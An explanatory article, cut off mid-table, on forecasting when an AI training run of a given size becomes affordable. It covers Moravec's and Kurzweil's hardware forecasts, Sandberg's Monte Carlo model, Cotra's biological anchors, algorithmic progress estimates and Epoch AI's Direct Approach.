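# Forecasting affordable AI training compute from hardware prices and spending

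## The question and the quantities it uses

Forecasting affordable training compute is a method for estimating the year in which some AI developer could pay for a training run of a given size. A training run is the computation that produces one trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. It excludes earlier experiments and the computation later used to answer users. The forecaster projects how much money a developer would spend on a single run and how much computation a dollar will buy, then multiplies the two. The forecaster then compares the result with an estimate of the computation needed to train a powerful system. This gives a date when a developer could pay for that training run, or a probability for each date.

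The best-known version of the method is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train such AI, rather than asking directly when it would arrive. The question about computation is narrower and easier to quantify.

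### Units and conversions

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure the total work in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or cluster. Confusing the two can throw an estimate off by many factors of ten. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

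A hypothetical chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would run well below that in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Cotra assumed a utilisation of one third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of her model. At that utilisation, the chip performs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, and a thousand such chips running for 100 days perform 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than PaLM's training took.

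If the chip rents for $1.20 an hour, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP and the whole run costs about $2.9 million. A rental price is convenient because it already includes electricity and the owner's profit. Hardware studies more often report price-performance, which is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. Converting this to FLOP per dollar requires multiplying by the utilisation and by the number of seconds the chip will work before its owner replaces it, and then allowing for running costs.

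Forecasters describe growth in several ways. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A doubling time is the number of years a steadily growing quantity takes to double, and it converts to yearly growth like this:

yearly growth = 2^(1 / doubling time in years) − 1

A quantity that doubles every 2.5 years grows by a factor of 2^0.4 = 1.32 each year, or about 32%. A doubling time of two years means 41% a year, and one year means 100%. Dividing 100% by 2.5 to get 40% a year is wrong because it ignores compounding, and over 25 years the error turns a gain of about 1,000 times into one of about 4,500. Some authors give yearly multiples instead. A figure of 1.4 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, means growth of 40% a year. Growing by an order of magnitude, or tenfold, takes about 3.3 doublings, which is a little over eight years at a doubling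 time of 2.5 years.

### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

The method rests on an identity:

affordable compute = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar

with both quantities on the right taken in the same year. Willingness to spend means the most that any one developer would pay for the compute of a single run. Because the two quantities multiply, so do their growth factors.

Suppose that in year 0 the most any developer would pay is $100 million, and that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, as with the imaginary chip. Affordable compute is then 10²⁶ FLOP. If spending doubles every year and FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, after four years spending will have grown 16-fold and FLOP per dollar fourfold, so affordable compute will have grown 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

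If the system needs 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the starting amount, affordable compute must double about ten times. Spending doubles every year and compute per dollar doubles every two years, so affordable compute doubles 1.5 times a year, and the developer can afford the run after roughly 6.6 years. By then the budget has grown a hundredfold to $10 billion, and each dollar buys ten times as much compute. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, the wait would have been 20 years.

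The faster affordable compute grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement changes the forecast date. If the true requirement is ten times higher than estimated, the date in this example slips by 2.2 years, or by 6.6 years if the budget is frozen. An accurate estimate of the requirement therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects spending to level off.

Cotra's version also includes a multiplier for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it as how much better a FLOP in some later year is than a FLOP in 2020. Physical compute times this multiplier is effective compute. The multiplier should be included in a forecast of when a capability becomes affordable, but not in a forecast of when somebody could pay for 10²⁹ actual operations.

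### Early forecasts: the price of running a brain

In the 1970s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was using hardware prices to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. He estimated how many operations per second would match the human brain, then looked for the year when a given budget would buy a machine that fast. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his answers changed.

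| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Assumed budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons labs | about 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

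His compute requirement rose a hundredfold across these estimates, while the budget he assumed fell by a factor of more than a million. His forecast therefore moved from the 1980s to 2030 mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. The change in budget also makes his record hard to score. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which includes a short history of such forecasts, reports that in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. That is a decade or two earlier than the date he remembered giving for a $10,000 machine. A supercomputer budget would explain a gap of that size.

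One reason to settle on $1,000 is the argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only once it is cheaper than a human. Moravec thought supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars would be powerful enough within a decade, but that their owners needed them for physics problems and had no reason to use them to imitate a person. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked him whether the computer that mattered was the median researcher's or the biggest one available to anybody. Hanson pointed out that if progress followed the power of individual machines, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

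Moravec answered with a toy model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer of 100 MIPS (million instructions per second), human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The researchers' computers become powerful enough in year 20. If there are instead only ten researchers, each with a computer a hundred times as powerful, the date moves up to year 14. This follows from the spending identity, since a hundredfold increase in the budget per researcher is worth between six and seven yearly doublings. Moravec did not believe the earlier date, because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time.

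Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He got it by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach this figure by 2010 and $1,000 of hardware to do so around 2023. He noted that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain figure would move the dates by relatively few years, which is true if growth is as fast as he assumed.

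Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* explicitly includes spending, but for the whole world. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, spending a trillion dollars a year at 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 buys new hardware capable of 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity he assigned to all living human brains combined. This total is little help in estimating what any one project could afford. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year, while his argument requires the total in existence, though it expects the two to be close if hardware lasts only a few years.

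### Putting distributions on the inputs

These forecasts mostly used point estimates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used probability distributions instead. The paper is about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and reproducing it in software. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios this way.

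In each scenario, the model randomly draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely. It also draws the level of biological detail the emulation must capture, which determines the computing power required. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data on computing power per dollar. Hardware is ready in the first year when the budget times computing power per dollar meets the requirement, an approach Sandberg credits to Toby Ord. The model draws separate random completion dates for scanning technology and neuroscience, and emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

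Among the scenarios in which hardware became good enough, the median date was 2064, with a quarter before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. In the other 20% of scenarios, hardware never became good enough. An earlier version of the paper, fitted to a different historical dataset, had a median of 2059, but 51% of its scenarios failed. The median differed by only five years while the share of failed scenarios more than halved, so a median that covers only successful scenarios can hide most of the effect of changing the data.

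Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post about the earlier version, objected to the S-curve, which brings the cost of computing close to a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg called the inputs his own guesses. The budget is also a weakness, because it varies between scenarios but never grows within one. He suggested replacing the range of budgets with real data on research funding.

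### Cotra's change: the price of training

Moravec, Kurzweil and Sandberg all asked how fast a computer would have to be to *run* something like a brain. Cotra asked how many operations it would take in total to *train* a system with comparable abilities, and estimated the answer from several comparisons with biology. The difference is large even with Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second. A machine learning at that speed for 30 years would perform about 10²³ operations, and a developer who wanted the same learning done in 100 days would need about 110 such machines.

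Moravec partly anticipated this in his 1998 paper. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the training once and copy the results into every robot sold. But the date he gave was for the cheap computer in the robot. The $1,000 criterion doesn't make sense for a training run, because the developer can spread the cost of one run over every copy of the model. The relevant budget is that of a large company or a government.

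According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

### Affordable, undertaken, sufficient, built

It is easy to slide from "someone could pay for this run" to "this AI will exist". At least four separate claims are involved:

- A run of a given size is affordable: some developer's willingness to spend, at that year's prices, covers it.
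- A developer undertakes the run.
- The compute is sufficient for the system in question, given the algorithms and data available.
- The system exists and works.

The method forecasts the first. Sufficiency enters as an assumption, through the estimate of required compute, and the other two need evidence from elsewhere.

An AI computation can be affordable without anyone running it. Moravec, for example, thought that supercomputers fast enough to match a brain would soon exist, but that nobody would use them for that purpose. Even a developer willing to pay for one enormous run may prefer several smaller ones, or may need the chips to serve customers.

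Hanson also questioned whether faster hardware would be sufficient. He granted that chess and speech recognition had improved along with hardware, but said many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help much. Kurzweil, though confident about his dates, called brain-scale hardware necessary but not sufficient, since somebody still had to work out the software.

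In Sandberg's model of brain emulation, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In about two scenarios out of five, then, a project could already pay for the computing power but had no emulation to run on it. Sandberg warned that these shares depend heavily on the model. They also do not apply to Cotra's case, because training a neural network requires no brain scanner.

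Descriptions of Cotra's result do not always distinguish between when the required compute becomes attainable and when transformative AI is developed. Hadshar, comparing Cotra's inputs with other forecasts, describes the output as the probability that the required compute would be attainable in a given year. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, written for lay readers, describes the work it summarises as forecasting the year by which transformative AI will be developed. Cotra expected the two to differ. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model gave too high a probability of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay a project after the money was available. For later decades she thought the probability was too low, because researchers would probably have found ways to build such a system other than scaling up the algorithms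 of 2020.

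## How much compute would be needed

Nobody has trained a transformative AI, so the compute it would need must be estimated. Cotra used a required-compute distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible sizes of the smallest training run that would produce one. She assumed the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and allowed researchers two to five years to work out how to use them. She accounted for later improvements separately, as algorithmic progress.

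Her distribution combines six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Each anchor has its own spread of estimates, and its weight in the table is the probability she assigned to it being the best guide to the true minimum.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
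| Genome | Brain-scale speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network that learns from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

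Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different figures: 10³² for the short horizon, 10³³ for the genome and 10³⁷ for the long horizon. It also mistakenly swaps the short- and long-horizon weights, giving them as 15% and 20%, which moves five percentage points of probability up by several orders of magnitude. The exact values should not be relied on heavily. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the work, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and said she had concentrated on the structure.

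### One lifetime, or all of evolution

The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For this figure, Cotra drew on a study for Open Philanthropy by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. The anchor takes 32 as the age when people are most productive. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by that age.

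Cotra thought the lifetime figure was far too low for a machine. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, had practised for 400,000 years of game time. Neither was close to transformative, so she multiplied the figure by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 10²⁷.

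She then set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. Her reason was that AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and plenty of companies could have paid for much larger runs if they had expected to get a transformative model. This change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and it raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸. The low end of the distribution is therefore based mainly on the fact that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, and only slightly on biology. By the same argument, the low end should rise each time somebody completes a much larger run without producing transformative AI.

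For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, similar to a nematode (a tiny worm). Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She put the chance that 10⁴¹ would be enough at 90%. She could see someone defending a 25% chance that it would fall short, but not 50%. By this estimate of evolution's computation, all of AlphaStar's training amounts to less than a second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

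### Effective horizon length

The other four anchors, which carry three quarters of the weight, use a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. Cotra set the first term at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because artificial networks might be less efficient than natural ones.

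The number of data points needed depends on the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Cotra noted that networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and guessed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. From earlier training runs, she estimated that a model with N parameters needs about 1,700 × N^0.8 data points.

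The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is one word for a model learning to predict the next word, but it might be months of work for a model learning to run a research programme, and all those months would count as a single data point.

Cotra gives the example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She set the horizon at one hour of play, since people need a few hours to get good at a game. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in brain size, with 3 billion parameters, that runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. It would need about 65 billion data points. At 3,600 subjective seconds per data point, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Her printed calculation uses 10¹¹ as the parameter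 count, but her result matches 3 billion. If one second of play were enough to judge each change to the model, the same training would cost about $60,000.

Her three neural network anchors differ only in this term. The short-horizon anchor runs from one second to 1,000 seconds, the medium from 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and the long from a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The longest horizon requires a billion times as much compute as the shortest.

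Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as fast as a person does. She doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning. Animals evolved their ability to learn through a similar process, with one test per generation of months or years.

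She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. Human trainers could reward a model early, as parents reward children for doing homework long before it benefits them. A long piece of reasoning can be broken into short steps that a model learns separately. And the part of a task that takes a long time to judge may be very simple. For example, a robot might have to learn to walk, which it can judge after each step, and to choose a direction, which it can judge only after 10,000 steps. If learning to walk takes a million data points and learning to choose a direction takes ten, the average horizon is 1.1 steps.

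Weighing these considerations is close to guesswork. In one of Cotra's toy models, a share *q* of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and according to Cold Takes, technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the report. Some of them thought the tasks that matter would all turn out to need relatively little training compute. Similarly, in the discussion *AI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a lot of short-horizon training with a little long-horizon training on top to be enough, which is partly why his distribution is a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's.

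Cotra's horizon is how long one must wait during training to judge a change to the model. The research organisation METR measures a different horizon, the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it relies on METR's measurements to argue that the anchor based on seconds has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are increasingly able to do those that take hours. If a model trained mostly to predict the next token can complete tasks lasting hours, that is some evidence for short horizons, since skills learned over seconds have evidently carried over to longer work. But developers now also train models on whole tasks, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

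The genome anchor pairs a long horizon (one to 32 years) with very few parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and Cotra considered how much compute training would take if the model had only that many parameters. She was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about the same size, which implies that the video game learner should have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, yet nobody had managed to build one.

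In 2022 a DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla cast doubt on the data term that the neural network and genome anchors share. It found that the best amount of training data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, not to that number raised to the power 0.8, as the anchors assume. Jacob Hilton calculated in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2022 post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model 100,000 times larger than models at the time would therefore need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same paper. The reader suggested that evolution may have built brains that are oversized for what they learn, because an animal can get more data only by living longer or thinking faster. A developer can buy more text, and so might match a person with a much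 smaller network. The two points don't simply cancel out, because Hilton takes the model's size as given and the reader questions whether the brain is the right guide to size.

### Why the width matters

The worked example in the first section assumed a single requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP, so it gave a single date. With a distribution of possible requirements, each increase in affordable compute slightly raises the probability that the requirement is met.

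The wider the distribution, the less probability each tenfold gain in affordable compute adds. If Cotra's 90% were spread evenly over the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution medians, each tenfold gain would add about seven percentage points. The real distribution is thicker in the middle and has long tails. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describe it as spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would make the average gain less than five points. If a forecaster were 90% confident that the requirement lay within a hundredfold range, each tenfold gain inside it would add 45 points on average.

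In the worked example, affordable compute grew tenfold every 2.2 years. Each tenfold gain adds seven percentage points to the probability that the system is affordable, so the probability rises by about three points a year, and no single year stands out as the likely date. An error of a factor of ten in today's largest budget also shifts the probability by only about seven points. An error in a growth rate has a much larger effect because it compounds.

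The width of the distribution matters less for the median than for the chance of an early date. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. But the chance of an early date depends heavily on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight. Whether those two belong in the mixture therefore matters a good deal for planning the next ten years.

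### How algorithmic progress lowers the requirement

A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress by shifting the whole distribution down each year, or by keeping it fixed and measuring affordable compute in effective FLOP. The two methods are equivalent if progress is equally fast for every anchor. If a system needs 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and the requirement halves every two years, it will need about 3 × 10³² FLOP in 2030.

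Cotra's main evidence was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained well-known image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. They found a similar pace in commercial software for optimisation problems, where solving times on fixed hardware halved every 13 months for 21 years.

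Cotra assumed slower progress than this. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on beating a narrow benchmark, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model, because none existed to measure. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain that varied by anchor. She acknowledged how much she relied on judgement and said some readers might reasonably adjust towards faster progress.

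Halving every two to three years means getting 1.3 to 1.4 times as much out of each FLOP every year. The Hernandez and Brown figure is 1.7 times. The more recent estimates are much higher:

- Epoch AI's figure, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, is 3 times a year, or a halving in under eight months. It is for language models, and tracks the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text.
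- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests onto one scale and estimated how fast the compute needed for a fixed score falls. They got about 6 times a year, but with a range from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.
- The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16 to 60 times a year in December 2025. This is for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to match something that an earlier model could already do.

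These figures measure different things, so a model can't use them interchangeably. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on text written by a stronger model, but the first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to learn from. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for predicting how soon others will match a leading system, but it would probably make a first transformative system look affordable too early. Even the lower estimates are based on things models can already do, so a forecaster has to assume that progress towards new capabilities will go at a similar pace. Astral Codex Ten attributes part of the disagreement between estimates to the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the savings on old, easy tasks such as matching AlexNet.

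Over ten years, a rate of 1.3 times a year compounds to a factor of about 14, and 3 times a year to about 59,000. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 25 percentage points on the evenly spread version of Cotra's distribution. This turned out to be the most damaging error in her forecast.

Anyone who uses a faster rate also has to revisit the limits on total gain. Cotra capped the gain for the medium-horizon anchor at a factor of 1,000. Starting from 2020, her halving time of two years would reach that cap in about 2040, while a rate of 3 times a year would have reached it in 2026.

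### Whether biology says anything about the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that evolution, a brain and an engineered system use computation so differently that knowing the total for one is almost no help in estimating the total for another. He saw Cotra's report as a more elaborate version of Moravec's failed forecast for 2010. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the long argument that followed the essay.

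He also expected the calculation to become irrelevant before the date it predicted. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but a smooth rate of improvement describes that change poorly. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his reasoning, either deep learning would succeed soon, or researchers would look for something better and find it before the 2050s. Both possibilities imply earlier dates than Cotra's.

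Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a way to bound the answer rather than pinpoint it. Cotra's calculation concerns a brute-force method, in which a developer trains one enormous model by trial and error. If that method would work with a given amount of compute, a better method could only make the date earlier. Karnofsky considered the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning already improves much faster than natural selection did.

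An upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is a good answer to someone who thinks the requirement might be far above anything people could ever afford, but it helps much less with estimating the middle of the distribution. The true requirement could still be 10²⁸ or 10³⁶ FLOP, and Cotra's choice between them depends on her judgements about horizon length and the weights she gives the anchors. If the anchors are only bounds, her median is closer to a "no later than" date than to a best guess, and Yudkowsky's objection to treating it as a best guess still holds.

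Cotra's 90% for this bound is also conditional on researchers having suitable data and training environments. Her total for evolution includes only the computation inside nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. A simple simulated world might add very little to the total, but nobody knows whether it would produce intelligence.

According to Astral Codex Ten, as of 2026 the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and performance has mostly kept improving predictably with scale. This supports using compute as the measure, but it doesn't show which anchor is right.

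### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach gets its distribution from measurements of language models. It is called direct because it predicts performance from scaling laws, whereas Cotra's method estimates a proxy for performance by comparing AI with brains, according to the explainer *Now this is forecasting*.

Barnett and Besiroglu start from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, which relates a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) to its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* it trains on:

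loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term *E* is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. What remains above *E* is a measure of how far the model's text still differs from human text, and it determines how much a judge would have to read to tell them apart:

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln(odds) / (loss − E)

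The odds are how sure the judge wants to be. The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than a perfect statistician would. Suppose the loss is 0.01 above *E* and the judge wants odds of 99 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. A perfect statistician then needs about 460 tokens, and an expert with a slowdown of 50 needs about 23,000.

Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human's over a long enough stretch, the model must be at least as competent as the human. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play brilliant Go in a style no human would use. Their result is therefore also an upper bound, which they call soft. It depends on how long the indistinguishable text has to be, rather than on how closely AI resembles a brain. They very roughly guessed, with 70% probability, that this length is between about 3,000 and 140,000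 tokens, with a slowdown between about 10 and 290.

Putting the medians of both guesses into the formula, along with the constants from the Chinchilla paper, gives a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. That is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, but the agreement is weak evidence because the range of estimates is so wide. With the published exponents, producing text that stays convincing for ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute, so the thirtyfold uncertainty in the slowdown alone becomes more than nine orders of magnitude in the compute estimate. The distribution also gave some probability to runs smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already carried out without producing transformative AI, so it needed an adjustment for that, as Cotra's did.

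The calculation also extrapolates the scaling law many orders of magnitude beyond the training runs that established it, and the law describes one family of models trained on one collection of text. But unlike the anchors, the calculation yields predictions that people can check now, on shorter texts. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring the slowdown experimentally by having human judges try to distinguish a model's output from human writing. Narrowing that thirtyfold range to threefold would cut the uncertainty it contributes by about six orders of magnitude.

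## Calculating the probability that enough compute is affordable

A forecaster who has a required-compute distribution and a projection of affordable compute can read off a probability for any year. It is the share of the distribution that lies at or below what a developer could afford that year, after allowing for better algorithms:

P(Y) = F( S(Y) × D(Y) × A(Y) )

- P(Y) is the probability that the required compute is affordable in year Y.
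- S(Y) is willingness to spend in year Y, in dollars.
- D(Y) is the FLOP that one dollar buys in year Y.
- A(Y) is the multiplier for algorithmic progress.
- F(x) is the probability that a transformative model needs x FLOP or less with the algorithms of 2020.

Because Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress vary by anchor, her version calculates each anchor separately and adds up the results:

P(Y) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ( S(Y) × D(Y) × Aᵢ(Y) )

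Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Fᵢ is the distribution that applies if anchor i is the right guide, Aᵢ is the algorithmic gain for that anchor, and Σ sums over the six anchors. When affordable effective compute equals an anchor's median, that anchor contributes half its weight. The 10% she reserved for requirements beyond every anchor contributes nothing, so the probability cannot exceed 90%, however much is spent.

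### Cotra's inputs for price and spending

Cotra's price forecast started from about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, based on the cost of renting an Nvidia V100 chip. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. This halving time was a compromise between the one to two years that Moore's law had implied until the mid-2000s and the three to four years of the 2008 to 2018 trend, both of which she noted in a passage quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She also set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, because she expected hardware progress to level off this century.

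Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would then double every two years. Hadshar sets out the reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra asked what a company might spend in 2040 if it had the prospect of building a transformative model. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times that, and could borrow against their value, so a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars looked possible. The whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final training run, so she estimated that the run would cost about $100 billion in 2040.

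She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on a comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and assumed that this GDP would grow by 3% a year.

### Affordable compute from 2025 to 2100

With hard limits, the two inputs are:

D(Y) = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((Y − 2025) / 2.5), up to 10²⁴

S(Y) = $1 billion × 2^((Y − 2025) / 2), up to 1% of GDP

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the spending limit that year would have been $210 billion. The limit rises by 3% a year.

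| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The budget reaches the GDP limit between 2042 and 2043, at about $400 billion. Until then, affordable compute grows tenfold every 3.7 years. Afterwards, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and a tenfold gain takes 7.5 years. The forecast reaches the price ceiling in 2078. After that, affordable compute grows by 3% a year, and the next tenfold gain would take nearly 80 years.

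According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra instead modelled price, spending and algorithmic progress as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then gradually flatten out. A logistic spending curve with the same early growth and the same limit reaches about $120 billion in 2040, close to the figure she was aiming for. The hard limit overstates the budget most in 2042, when the budget is twice as high as on the logistic curve. By 2050 the gap is less than 10%.

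### Reading off the probability

The remaining inputs are algorithmic progress and the shape of each anchor's distribution. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves compute requirements every 2 to 3.5 years, and a single figure of 2.5 years is close enough for a calculation by hand. Hadshar's version of the model starts these gains in 2025 and limits them to a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

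Cotra's anchor distributions have irregular shapes. A simple substitute for each is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the anchor's median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About two thirds of the probability then lies within a factor of 1,000 of the median.

Take the medium-horizon anchor in 2050. Affordable compute is 2.1 × 10³² FLOP and algorithms have improved a thousandfold, so affordable effective compute is 2.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That is seven times the anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴, or 0.84 orders of magnitude above it, which is 0.28 standard deviations. A bell curve has 61% of its area below that point. The anchor has a weight of 30%, so it contributes 18 percentage points. The same steps for all six anchors give:

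| Anchor | Algorithmic gain by 2050 | Chance that the anchor's requirement is met | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 100 | 98% | 5% | 4.9 |
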